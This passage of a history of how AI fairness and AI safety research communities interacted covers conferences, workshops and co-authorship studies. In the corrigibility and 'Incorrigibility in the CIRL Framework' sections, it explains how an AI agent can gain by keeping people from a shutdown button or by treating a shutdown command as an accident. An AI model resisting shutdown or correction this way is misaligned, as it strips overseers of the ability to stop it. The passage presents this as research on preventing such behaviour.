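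The record contains very little about safety researchers, and the petition, the Johns Hopkins letter and the published survey results do not show whether they supported the change of name, opposed it or took no interest. The petition's page shows how many people supported it but not who they were. The letter came from a single university, and the survey results divide respondents by gender and region, not by field of research.

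A few people with links to the safety community did speak publicly. Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft who had organised a study of AI's long-term future in 2008 and 2009, called Lum's essay "powerful and important". Dean, whose laboratory employed some of the researchers who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thanked Lum for her courage and later co-wrote the article in favour of renaming. Mohamed, one of the four advisers to the diversity chairs, worked at DeepMind, where Shane Legg and others studied safety. But none of the three was mainly a safety researcher, and each might have done the same without that link.

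Musk, a donor to safety research, appears in the dispute only because he reportedly joked about the acronym. His conduct is not evidence of what the researchers he funded thought. Some of them may have signed the petition, voted in the survey or complained privately to the board, as Lum had done with the Bayesian society before she wrote her essay.

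## The AI, Ethics and Society conference of 2018

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) first met in New Orleans from 1 to 3 February 2018, about eight weeks after NIPS ended in Long Beach. AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is a scientific society whose annual conference covers all of AI, including logic and planning as well as machine learning. Fairness and safety researchers mostly had separate workshops at NIPS and ICML, but the founders of AIES invited papers on both subjects and scheduled them in the same room.

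### The AAAI workshops of 2015 to 2017

AIES followed three one-day workshops at AAAI's own conference. The first met in Austin, Texas, on 25 January 2015. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher based in Australia, edited its papers and chaired the next two workshops. *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015), a speaker's account from the University of Liverpool, describes an audience made up of people who wanted society to use AI ethically and people, including the speaker, who wanted to make machines that behave ethically.

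The index of the papers, dblp's *AAAI Workshop* (2015), has 14 entries. Judging by their titles, five papers dealt with problems the safety community had raised, such as "Friendly Artificial Intelligence" and agents that corrupt their own rewards. No title mentioned bias or discrimination, although the first FAT/ML workshop had met only six weeks earlier.

The best known of the 14 is "Corrigibility", by Nate Soares and three colleagues. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) gives their definition: an AI system is corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent has reasons to resist. If an agent expects 100 points for finishing a job and 50 for shutting down when somebody presses a button, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 150, it gains by getting somebody to press it. The designers could remove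 both motives by making shutdown worth exactly what the agent expects from carrying on, but the agent would then have no reason to keep the button working, or to build one into any program it writes to help with the job. Soares and colleagues examined several proposals and found none that met all their requirements.

Safety had an even larger place at the second workshop, in Phoenix on 13 February 2016. In the morning, Jessica Taylor presented quantilization and Walsh gave a talk called "Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen" (the singularity is a supposed runaway growth in machine intelligence). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had the afternoon. According to Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues' *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program* (2016), about a dozen recipients of the safety grants funded by Elon Musk gave short talks. The institute's schedule, *AI, Ethics and Society*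 (2016), lists Stuart Russell on value alignment, Paul Christiano on human oversight, Percy Liang on detecting failures and Francesca Rossi on safety constraints.

The third workshop met in San Francisco on 4 February 2017. According to AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* (2017), it ended with a panel called "Value Alignment: what and how?", which included Russell and Walsh. The organisers' list of topics included jobs, weapons and safeguards, but not discrimination.

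Over three years, the workshops had brought safety researchers together with machine ethicists, who study how to give a machine moral rules or judgement. The programmes list few, if any, fairness researchers of the FAT/ML kind.

### The launch

ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI) announced the new conference on 20 September 2017 in a post titled *New Conference* (2017). The organisers named four areas of public concern, which they thought only an effort across many disciplines could address: "value alignment, data bias and data policy, regulations, and workforce displacement". Their twelve suggested topics included "Human-level AI", "Controlling AI" and "Fairness and Transparency in AI systems". Researchers on advanced AI therefore had an obvious heading to submit under, which the first FAT* call did not offer.

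Like the founders of FAT*, the organizers let authors publish only an abstract and keep the full paper for a journal. Reviewing was single-blind, according to AIES's *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, so reviewers knew who had written each paper.

Each of the four programme chairs had an area, as AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) sets out.

| Chair | Area | Based at |
|---|---|---|
| Huw Price | Philosophy | Cambridge |
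| Francesca Rossi | AI research | IBM and Padova |
| Gary Marchant | Law | Arizona State |
| Jason Furman | Jobs | Harvard |

Furman had been President Obama's chief economist. Price had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and Rossi had spoken among the FLI grantees in Phoenix. Price and Rossi both knew the safety community well, though neither worked only on long-term risks. No chair had comparable links with FAT/ML.

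The conference's six sponsors were IBM, the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, Tulane University, DeepMind Ethics & Society, FLI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports work on threats to civilisation. Their money supported students, invited speakers and social events, and kept the registration fee down. The guide does not list how much each one gave.

The committee accepted 61 of 162 submitted papers, or 38% (Springer Professional, 2019). FAT* received fewer than half as many submissions that year but had more attendees. In their retrospective for the newsletter AI Matters' *Annotated Table of Contents* (2018), Benjamin Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei, who presented papers at AIES, reported that registration sold out at over 300.

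### The programme

The conference opened on Thursday evening with a public panel at Tulane. AIES's *Panels* (2018) gives its title as "What will Artificial Intelligence bring? Discussing the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". The panellists were Furman, the philosopher Paula Boddington, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the roboticist Peter Stone. None of them was mainly a safety researcher, though FLI had funded Boddington's work on codes of ethics. The panel's description repeated the call's list of value alignment, bias, regulation and jobs, but did not mention superhuman intelligence. According to Kuipers and Mattei, the panel filled the auditorium and touched on all the conference's major topics. The organisers may have chosen the title to attract the public.

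Friday began with Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad of MIT, who had built a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill, for instance one passenger or three pedestrians. About 3 million people had made 40 million such decisions. Rahwan and Awad stressed that the results describe people's attitudes and do not establish what is right, but Kuipers and Mattei noted that readers kept treating the results as moral guidance. The experiment is relevant to both communities because anyone who wants a machine to have human values has to decide what to do when people in different countries disagree.

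The first two sessions of papers came next, one straight after the other.

| Time | Session | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 10:15–11:15 | Value alignment | Choosing norms by moral values; preferences and ethical principles; shutdown commands; a robot that learns how to move politely among people |
| 11:15–12:15 | Bias and fairness | Bias in judging comments; a general method for fair classifiers; fair decision trees; auditing a model whose workings are secret |

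Furman chaired both sessions. In each, four presenters had ten minutes apiece, including a few questions, and then formed a panel for the last twenty minutes. Neither panel therefore included authors from both sessions. The audience could ask the fairness panel about shutdown commands, but nobody on it had written about them.

Attendees still had a better chance of hearing about both subjects at AIES than at NIPS, because there was no competing session. The poster session that morning also mixed the topics. All four fairness speakers were due to show posters in it, as was Ryan Carey, who had spoken about shutdown. There is no record of whether they talked to each other.

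The main stage had a talk on discrimination on Friday afternoon and one on alignment on Saturday. In the first, Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union spoke about AI in criminal justice. In the second, the philosopher Patrick Lin argued that good values do not settle every decision. For example, there may be no right answer to how close a self-driving car should drive to a cyclist on one side and a lorry on the other.

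### What the 61 papers were about

AIES's list of accepted papers gives a better idea of the conference's balance than its invited talks do. The count below assigns each paper to one subject based on its title. "Fairness" covers papers whose titles name bias, fairness or discrimination in decisions about people. "Safety" covers papers about losing control of a system, accidents, or a race to build AI. "Machine ethics" covers papers about moral rules, norms and values in machines, and the moral status of machines.

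| Subject | Papers | Of these, given as talks |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | 16 | 9 |
| Fairness | 11 | 4 |
| Law, regulation and policy | 7 | 7 |
| Explanation and privacy | 6 | 1 |
| Ethics in design and research practice | 5 | 3 |
| Safety | 3 | 3 |
| Other | 13 | 5 |

Fairness accounts for 18% of the papers and safety for 5%. Of the three papers counted as safety, only Carey's was plainly about the problems with reward and control that the safety community studies. The other two were about regulating accidents and about the AI race. Most of the machine ethics papers belong to an older line of research on moral rules and dilemmas, but a broader definition of safety would include some of them, since a robot that learns social norms is learning something about what people want.

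The safety community influenced the workshops, the sponsorship and the choice of chairs, but not the papers. Perhaps its members submitted few. They could send technical work to ICML and NIPS, and a six-page paper on philosophy or policy would do less for a career in machine learning.

Kuipers and Mattei were enthusiastic about the conference but wrote that the papers were "all over the place", often with little connection to each other. Kuipers compared it to his first big AI conference, in 1973, which had also inspired him.

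### A shutdown command and an abusive comment

Carey's paper, "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework", was a reply to an optimistic idea about the off-switch. CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the game in which only the person knows what earns the reward. Russell and his colleagues had argued, in work that they presented at the 2017 workshop, that a robot in this position has a reason to let people switch it off. Let *U* be the value to its owner of some action. The robot does not know *U*, but a sensible owner will stop it when *U* is negative. Waiting for the owner's decision is therefore worth:

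*E*[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(*E*[*U*], 0)

Here *E* is the robot's expectation, and the right-hand side is the expected value of acting at once or of switching itself off, whichever is higher. If the robot thinks *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6.

Carey showed that a programming mistake can remove the incentive. Suppose the programmers left out the possibility that the action is harmful, so the robot is certain that *U* is +10. It also believes that its owner presses the switch by accident 5% of the time. Waiting is then worth 9.5 and acting 10, so the robot ignores the switch. It interprets the press as an accident even though the owner is pressing the switch because something has gone wrong. Carey wanted systems whose obedience to a shutdown command depends on one small module that people can check, rather than on all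 of the robot's beliefs about human values. He also described difficulties with simple ways of doing this.

In the next session, John Li, Lucas Dixon and colleagues discussed software that scores online comments for abuse. Their training data came from discussions among Wikipedia's editors. Words such as "gay" were disproportionately common in the abusive comments, so a model learned to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse and gave high scores to harmless sentences about being gay.

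They measured the problem by comparing false-positive rates. If FPR is the share of all harmless comments that the model flags, and FPR*ₜ* the share of harmless comments containing the term *t*, the measure is the sum over all the chosen terms of:

|FPR − FPR*ₜ*|

If the overall rate is 5%, and the rates for two terms are 35% and 20%, the differences from the overall rate total 30 + 15 = 45 percentage points. The remedy was to add harmless passages containing the terms, which Li and colleagues took from Wikipedia articles. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 comments that contain a term are abusive, compared with 10% of comments in general. Adding 2,000 harmless passages that contain the term lowers the abusive share to 10%. The method needs no change to the model, but it protects only the terms that somebody thought to list.

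The two papers were scheduled separately, but in both, a model is wrong about people because its makers left something out. An agent that learned human preferences from data like the Wikipedia comments might be confidently wrong about what a minority wants. If it then treated that minority's objections as mistakes, it would have both the problem Carey describes and the one Li describes.

### The two best papers

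Two papers shared the best paper award, sponsored by the Partnership on AI, an association of technology companies and non-profits. One, by Rahul Iyer and colleagues, presented a way to show which objects on the screen affect a game-playing program's estimates. The program estimates the value *Q* of each move in the current state of the game. Iyer and colleagues erased one object at a time from the picture and recalculated the estimate. If the estimate for moving left is 12 points with a ghost on the screen and 20 without it, the ghost lowers the estimate by 8. Repeating this for every object produces a picture of their effects that a person can read. The technique doesn't show why an object has its effect, and it works best on a screen with separate objects.

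The other winner was "An AI Race: Rhetoric and Risks", by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. They were concerned that politicians and companies had begun to describe AI as a race for strategic advantage. According to an attendee's notes (Abel, 2018, *AAAI 2018 Notes*), they saw risks at three stages. Talk of a race can by itself discourage the broad debate that the subject needs, and can start a real race. In a real race, developers may neglect safety, and conflict becomes more likely. If somebody wins, power may end up in very few hands.

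The argument's most original claim is that talk can start a race, and a small model shows when this holds. Suppose two companies are developing the same product, which is worth 36 million to whichever finishes first. Each can test it properly or skip the tests and finish sooner. If both do the same, each gets 18 million on average. Each company that skips the tests has a 20% chance of causing an accident, and any accident costs both companies 100 million.

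| | The other tests | The other skips |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 18 | −20 |
| Skip | 36 − 20 = 16 | 18 − 36 = −18 |

The figures are the first company's expected gains in millions. When both companies skip testing, the chance of at least one accident is 36%. A company does better by testing if it expects its rival to test, but slightly better by skipping if it expects its rival to skip. With these numbers, it switches to skipping when it thinks its rival is more likely than not to skip. A minister who announces that a ruthless race is under way could therefore cause one, even if nothing about the technology has changed.

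Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended other ways of talking about AI, such as cooperation on safety-critical systems and development for the common good. In the model, this works as long as companies skip the tests only because they believe their rival will. If the prize rises to 60 million, a company whose rival tests can expect 40 million from skipping and 30 million from testing, so skipping is more profitable whatever the rival does. Better rhetoric cannot help then, and the companies need enforced rules. Marchant, who spoke in the same session, admitted that the informal standards he favoured were hard to enforce.

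Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned, according to Abel, that talking about how powerful AI could become may itself be hazardous. This warning is in tension with the safety community's own habits, because people who want governments to prepare for advanced AI have to explain why it matters, and a general may hear the explanation as a reason to develop it first.

The paper covers both sides of the usual division between present and more distant concerns. It discusses autonomous weapons and competition between companies, which were present concerns, and the concentration of power, which was a more distant one. The organisers put it in a session on governance with three papers about regulation.

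### Who chose the papers

The programme committee had 44 members, including Russell, Viktoriya Krakovna (listed as Victoria), Cave, and Shahar Avin of CSER. Boddington, Walsh, Kuipers and Judy Goldsmith, who had helped to organise the 2017 workshop, were also members. The committee included none of the seven organisers of the 2015 FAT/ML workshop and none of the general or programme chairs of FAT*. The Wallach on the list is Wendell, not Hanna Wallach of FAT/ML.

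Fairness researchers took part as authors. Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, both track chairs of FAT*, had a poster with three colleagues on fairness in learning by trial and error. Krishna Gummadi and Adrian Weller co-authored a paper on finding news articles that are acceptable to readers with opposing political views. Weller had organised workshops on reliable machine learning, so the paper brought together fairness and safety researchers, but it was about neither discrimination nor safety.

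The two conferences were organised at almost the same time, and the FAT* committee had its own reviewing to do that winter, which may explain part of the gap. It cannot explain why the three AAAI workshops had also paid so little attention to fairness. AIES added data bias to an existing partnership between machine ethics and safety, while the people who had spent years studying data bias were building a separate institution.

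A lack of interest at AAAI was not the reason either. Cynthia Dwork lectured on discrimination and bias at the main AAAI conference on the Tuesday after AIES, according to Abel's notes, and Percy Liang spoke there the next day on evaluating machine learning.

### Honolulu and the argument for a bridge

The second AIES met in Honolulu on 27 and 28 January 2019. According to AIES (2019), its chairs were Vincent Conitzer for computer science, Gillian Hadfield for law and policy, Shannon Vallor for philosophy and Andrew McAfee for the economy. Conitzer and Vallor had been on the first committee. Hadfield had compared rewards to incomplete contracts and, according to the 2019 call for papers, also had a position at OpenAI.

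Conitzer, Hadfield and Vallor (2019) wrote the welcome to the proceedings, *AIES 2019 program chairs' welcome*. According to the copy on Springer Professional, 34 papers were given as talks and 35 as posters with a brief presentation. The welcome lists "algorithmic fairness" first among the session themes and has no theme called safety or value alignment. The theme names understate the safety content, though, since Anca Dragan gave an invited talk about a robot and a person working out the goal together, which is the idea behind CIRL.

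In the abstract for another invited talk (AIES, *Invited talks*, 2019), the law professor Ryan Calo pointed out that calling AI a global project suggests different policies from calling it a race that America must not lose. He also thought that talk of "ethics" could draw attention away from law.

In the same month, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published their short article on bridging near-term and long-term concerns. Their main point was that today's policies shape what people can do about later systems. For example, a government might set up an office to inspect credit-scoring software. The office would hire inspectors, gain legal powers and learn how companies hide faults. If more dangerous systems appeared ten years later, that office would probably have to deal with them. Safety researchers would therefore have a reason to care how well it works now, even if they don't study credit scoring.

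Early decisions can also do lasting damage. At the 2018 governance session, Matthijs Maas warned that setting up a global regulator too early would make governance depend on a single institution, and that if it failed, people would trust the next attempt less. This supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the present shapes the future, but it also means that linking the two subjects more closely carries risks. For example, an office designed around credit scores might treat every later system the same way.

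The argument gives the two sides unequal reasons to cooperate. Under it, safety researchers have reason to care about present problems because of what comes later. Fairness researchers already care about these problems, and may not want their work to be valued as preparation for something else. Cooperation is more likely to last if both sides get something they already wanted, which for fairness researchers could be practical help, such as better tools for testing models or allies in asking for regulation.

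### Later conferences

AIES still meets, and in Madrid in October 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues presented an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with the help of a simulated language model. When the model favoured candidates of one race, participants followed its preference in up to 90% of cases. The experiment was about discrimination, but the result also matters to safety researchers who rely on human oversight, because people who can overrule a system may not do so.

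The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has both subjects in its name. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before governments met there for a summit on AI, and its second there a year later. Two scientific societies created AIES mainly as a place to present and publish research, while the newer association also tries to influence policy. Its president, Stuart Russell, reviewed papers for the first AIES and sat on the closing panels of the 2016 and 2017 workshops. Safety researchers had again invited others to combine the two subjects.

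## The cases compared: how far the communities mixed

In most of the eight cases, fairness and safety researchers appeared on the same programme. Far fewer cases involved the same people or produced joint papers, and causal modelling was the only one in which one community took a method from the other and built on it. In the table, "none known" means a lack of evidence, not proof that nothing happened.

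| Case | Same programme | Same people | Joint papers | Same methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAT/ML, 2014–2018 | No | None known | None known | Related questions, no known borrowing |
| NIPS symposia, 2015–2016 | Yes, mostly in separate sessions | Dwork, Legg and Liang on one panel; Weller organised both symposia | None known | Interpretability, as a topic |
| Safety workshops, 2016–2019 | Only at Safe ML in 2019 | Chiappa as organiser, Barocas as reviewer | None known | A shared scheme for sorting problems |
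| Main-programme papers, 2016–2018 | Yes, the same proceedings | Liang and Weller | Fairness papers co-written by organisers of safety workshops | Robust optimisation, which came from statistics |
| Tutorial and keynote, 2017 | Yes, on successive days | None known | One article citing both sides | None known |
| Causal models, 2017–2022 | No event of their own | Carey, Chiappa and Everitt | Two joint results | Yes, with citations |
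| Conduct and the name, 2017–2018 | The conference itself | Many fairness researchers, no known safety researchers | None known | None |
| AIES, 2018 | Yes, in the same room | Safety researchers on the committee, fairness researchers as authors | One, on neither subject | None known |

### Format, money and what the two groups shared

Workshop organisers chose their own speakers, so those running FAT/ML and "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" could go for years without inviting anyone from the other community. In the main programme, reviewers judged papers one at a time and accepted work on both subjects, but nothing required the authors to meet. AIES exposed each group to the other's work the most because its sessions were in a single room, but the speakers still sat on separate panels.

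Members of the 2015 panel on research priorities had to do more, because they had to answer each other. According to CSER, Weller moderated the panel, and its eight members had 80 minutes, or ten minutes each if the audience asked no questions. Dwork said that the others needed to define interpretability, but there wasn't enough time for anyone to work out a definition with her.

Organisations concerned with long-term risk paid for many of the events that the two communities shared. The Future of Life Institute co-sponsored the 2015 symposium and AIES, and CSER supported both the law symposium and the workshop on reliable machine learning. The fairness community is not known to have made a comparable offer, and the first FAT* call had no heading for safety. Safety researchers wanted machine learning researchers to take them seriously, while the founders of FAT* mostly wanted to attract lawyers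 and social scientists. The invitations therefore went mainly from safety researchers to fairness researchers, and the hosts, who chose the labels, listed fairness under "near-term safety". AIES still accepted more papers on fairness than on safety despite its safety sponsors, so money did not decide the content.

How far the two groups mixed depended more on what they shared than on who paid. People can share a stage without changing their work. A grievance can unite people more closely, but harassment and the name "NIPS" had nothing to do with anyone's view of AI risk, so the campaign had no particular reason to bring fairness and safety researchers together. One of its supporters, Peter Henderson, who gave the conference the address neurips.com, was also the first author of a talk on the ethics of dialogue systems in AIES's 2018 programme. That paper discussed both bias and safety, which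 few others did.

Through causal modelling, each community gained something it could use. Everitt and colleagues needed the definition of counterfactual fairness for their theorem about unfair policies, and fairness researchers gained the theorem. Shared mathematics was not enough to make the communities mix, since both could take robust optimisation straight from statistics. The work on causal modelling also involved Chiappa, who knew both fairness and safety.

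### The people who connected the events

The next table lists nine people who had a role in several events or whose work connected fairness and safety. It starts from four likely candidates (Weller, Liang, Krakovna and Dwork) and adds others whose names recur on the published rosters.

| Person | Roles at events | Work joining the two subjects or communities |
|---|---|---|
| Adrian Weller | Organised both NIPS symposia, three workshops on reliable machine learning and Safe ML; author at AIES 2018 | Fairness paper with Gummadi and Zafar, NIPS 2017 |
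| Percy Liang | Spoke at the 2015 symposium and the 2016 AAAI workshop; helped to organise workshops on reliable machine learning | Fairness paper with Hashimoto, ICML 2018 |
| Viktoriya Krakovna | Helped with the 2015 symposium; reviewed for AIES 2018; organised Safe ML | None known |
| Cynthia Dwork | Sat on two panels at the 2015 symposium; lectured at KDD 2017 and AAAI 2018 | None known |
| Solon Barocas | Co-founded FAT/ML; sat on a panel at the law symposium; taught the 2017 tutorial; reviewed for Safe ML | None known |
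| Moritz Hardt | Co-founded FAT/ML; taught the 2017 tutorial | FAT* 2019 paper with Dragan and Milli |
| Anca Dragan | Spoke at the NIPS 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning; organised "Aligned Artificial Intelligence"; spoke at AIES 2019 | FAT* 2019 paper with Hardt |
| Silvia Chiappa | Organised Safe ML; taught the ICML 2019 tutorial on safety | Causal paper with Carey and Everitt, 2022 |
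| Ryan Carey | Presented at AIES 2018 and Safe ML | Causal papers with Everitt, 2021 and 2022 |

The links depended on a few people. Weller helped to organise six of the events, and without him the law symposium and the safety workshops would have shared little besides a sponsor. Everitt and Carey co-wrote both of the joint causal results, so if they had taken other jobs, the clearest example of borrowing might not exist.

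Taking part in more events did not reliably lead to joint papers. Krakovna and Barocas each had a role in several events, but neither is known to have written a paper with someone from the other community in these years. Most joint papers were written by colleagues. Hardt, Dragan and Milli were all at Berkeley, and Chiappa and Everitt were both at DeepMind. People who work in the same building can discuss a half-formed idea twice in a week, which is difficult at a conference that meets once a year.

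Weller's work with Krishna Gummadi is the best candidate for a link that an event helped to create. Gummadi spoke at Weller's law symposium in December 2016. They published a fairness paper together at NIPS a year later, and their paper on news articles appeared at AIES two months after that. However, they may have known each other before the symposium. It is unclear which community Weller belonged to, since he organised events on both subjects. If he belonged to neither, his papers with Gummadi mainly show that some people never chose between the two communities, rather than that the communities mixed.

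The table is biased because it began with people who seemed likely to connect the two groups. Larger studies avoid that bias by collecting thousands of papers, but the best of them start in 2020. Rosters also leave out people who only attended, and nobody recorded the informal conversations.

### Co-authorship from 2020 on

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured who co-authors papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML, AIES and FAccT. The 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML were not included. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. "Ethics" in their study covers fairness along with privacy, misinformation, labour and other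 subjects.

Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as "pure safety" if it had only safety keywords, "pure ethics" if it had only ethics keywords, and "mixed" otherwise. Only 609 papers (9.5%) were mixed. They also classified each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers, and drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two papers.

Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors of the same kind. If the same authors had paired up at random, the figure would have been about 51%, so the separation is real. But the 83.1% apparently leaves out half the people in the network. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of these authors as mixed, and their other percentages fit the total only if links to those authors do not count. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations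 with other ethics authors. For every 1,000 links between two safety authors, that implies about 361 links between a safety author and an ethics author, and 773 between two ethics authors:

(1,000 + 773) / (1,000 + 773 + 361) = 83.1%

This matches the published figure exactly, so the figure cannot include the mixed authors. The result therefore shows that specialists rarely write with specialists of the other kind. It is much weaker evidence about the field as a whole, where the typical repeat author had used both vocabularies.

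Roytburg and Miller also looked for brokers, people who link the two communities. In a co-authorship network, a chain of joint papers can connect two people who have never worked together. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics authors, a concentration similar to the pattern in the table of nine people. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random across the same network, the figure was still 52.9%. The concentration therefore mainly reflects how researchers collaborate, and only slightly the divide between safety and ethics. A few professors have a great many co-authors, and most chains between any two groups would pass through them.

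Chain lengths show a similar pattern. Chains of five or fewer links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. The share was 23.6% for pairs of safety authors and 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to be connected this closely to a safety author than to another ethics author. Safety authors seem to form a fairly close group, while the ethics label seems to cover several separate groups.

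### How sorting can create or hide a divide

All these figures depend on how researchers sort the papers. Roytburg and Miller's safety list includes "interpretability" and "explainability", and their ethics list includes "transparency". If two people each develop a way to tell an applicant why a bank refused a loan, and one calls it explainability and the other transparency, the lists can place them in different communities solely because they chose different words.

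Keywords can also make the two communities look more mixed than they were. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which appear in papers on almost any topic. A paper on group fairness that mentions validation could count as mixed even if its authors had no contact with safety researchers. When Roytburg and Miller tried the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the false-positive rate was 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they added the language model. But they used the model only to choose which papers to keep in the study, and still relied on keywords to determine each paper's side.

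*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model for the whole classification, because a word like "alignment" can refer to lining up images or to human values. The model classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts, and identified 4,226 as ethics and 2,182 as safety. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when it overtook ethics.

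Silva asked whose harm counts as a safety problem. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named black communities. Some of this follows from the definitions, which required the model to class social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper studied it mainly as a safety problem. Silva acknowledges this and adds a measure that does not depend on how papers were classified. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

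The method could not have found much mixing, however, because it gave each paper only one class. It also defined safety narrowly, as work on highly capable systems, and put robustness and explanation for ordinary models in a separate class. By that definition, perhaps five of the 35 papers at the Safe ML workshop would count as safety, compared with about 32 by Roytburg and Miller's keywords. One of the five, according to Krakovna, was a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for private regulators that companies would have to hire and governments would oversee. Such a regulator could inspect a lender's credit scores as easily as it could inspect an advanced agent, so even that paper could be classed as either fairness or safety.

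Sorting papers by venue can misclassify them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a study with a broader aim, counts every paper at AIES and FAccT since 2018 as AI ethics. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) likewise treats the two conferences as part of the history of AI ethics. That method would make Carey's paper on shutdown commands an ethics paper, although it is among the clearest examples of safety research at the first AIES.

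None of these figures measures the 2010s directly. Roytburg and Miller's data start in 2020, as do Silva's, and most workshop papers from the earlier period never appeared in the proceedings that such studies collect. In Silva's data, 85% of the safety papers date from 2024 and 2025, when language models had drawn thousands of new people into the field, so a pooled figure for 2020–2025 mostly describes those two years. Many of the researchers it covers were probably still students when FAT/ML held its last meeting.

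### What the rest of the field valued

One study does cover part of the period. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), read the 100 most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They marked every quality presented as desirable in more than 3,500 sentences from the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions.

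| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Justice, autonomy or respect for persons | 0% |

Only 15% of the papers gave any reason why their project met a need in society, and 68% did not mention one. Two of the 100 mentioned possible harm, and only one of those discussed it. Over the same decade, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55%.

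Judging values is partly subjective. Pairs of readers agreed on 87% of their decisions, but their agreement on the values in each paper was only moderate after correcting for chance (0.45, where 1 is perfect). The most cited papers are also not typical, and most of the percentages combine papers from years a decade apart, so they cannot show whether attitudes changed between 2009 and 2018. Birhane and colleagues read the papers by hand because keyword searches, which they also tried, favoured values that are easy to spot and missed those expressed indirectly.

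A fairness researcher who objected to false-positive rates and a safety researcher who worried about reward hacking disagreed about which harms mattered most, but both thought that a paper should consider harm. Almost none of the field's most influential papers did. Both groups therefore had more to gain from persuading the rest of the field than from persuading each other, which may be another reason they spent so little effort on joint work.

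*On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018) supports the same conclusion. It counts ethics-related words in paper titles from six leading AI and robotics conferences, including NIPS and ICML, between 1981 and 2017, and concludes that ethical issues had been absent from the main tracks. That claim is too strong for NIPS 2016 and 2017, where reviewers accepted several papers on fairness. A search for ethics-related words might miss a title such as *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

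### Whether there were two camps

The idea of two communities may be too simple. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that recent discussion has tied AI safety too closely to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). They warn that this may shut out researchers who work on safety for other reasons, lead the public to think that safety is only about extreme scenarios, and turn people who doubt those scenarios against safety measures in general.

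Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer reviewed. They searched two large databases in November 2023 for papers on AI that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They kept only papers whose authors gave safe AI as a motive. The largest of the eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in the training data. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the papers on malevolent or superintelligent machines. They conclude from this review that AI safety continues the older engineering work that makes aircraft and power stations safe.

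The review's argument that safety research covers many subjects is convincing despite the limits of its search, and the mix of speakers at "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" supports it. Searching for "robust" tilts the results toward papers on robustness, and, as the review acknowledges, the databases leave out most preprints and all the online forums where people discuss existential risk.

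But some safety researchers formed a narrower community within this broad subject. Krakovna, Christiano, Leike and Hadfield-Menell kept appearing at the same events, cited one another and in several cases had the same funders. An engineer who studied mislabelled photographs may have been doing safety research by this definition without knowing any of them. The definition also counts a fairness researcher's use of robust statistics as some contact with safety as a subject, even if that researcher had no contact with the people who worried about advanced AI.

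In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published in Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh recommends keeping unlikely catastrophes in view while giving priority to risks people can already measure. Many fairness researchers could accept that ranking. It would appeal less to someone who thinks the catastrophes are likely, or that the warning will come too late for anyone to measure the risk.

### Lasting links or parallel programmes

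One reading of the eight cases is that the conferences built lasting links between the communities. If so, people who met at the events should later have written papers together. Carey fits this well. He presented at AIES in 2018 and at Safe ML in 2019, which Chiappa helped organise, and published a paper with her in 2022. Weller and Gummadi fit it too. Some institutional changes also lasted. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) notes that since 2020 NeurIPS has listed AI safety, fairness, accountability and privacy under one heading, "Social Aspects of ML". Three years earlier, its call for papers had an entry for fairness but none for safety.

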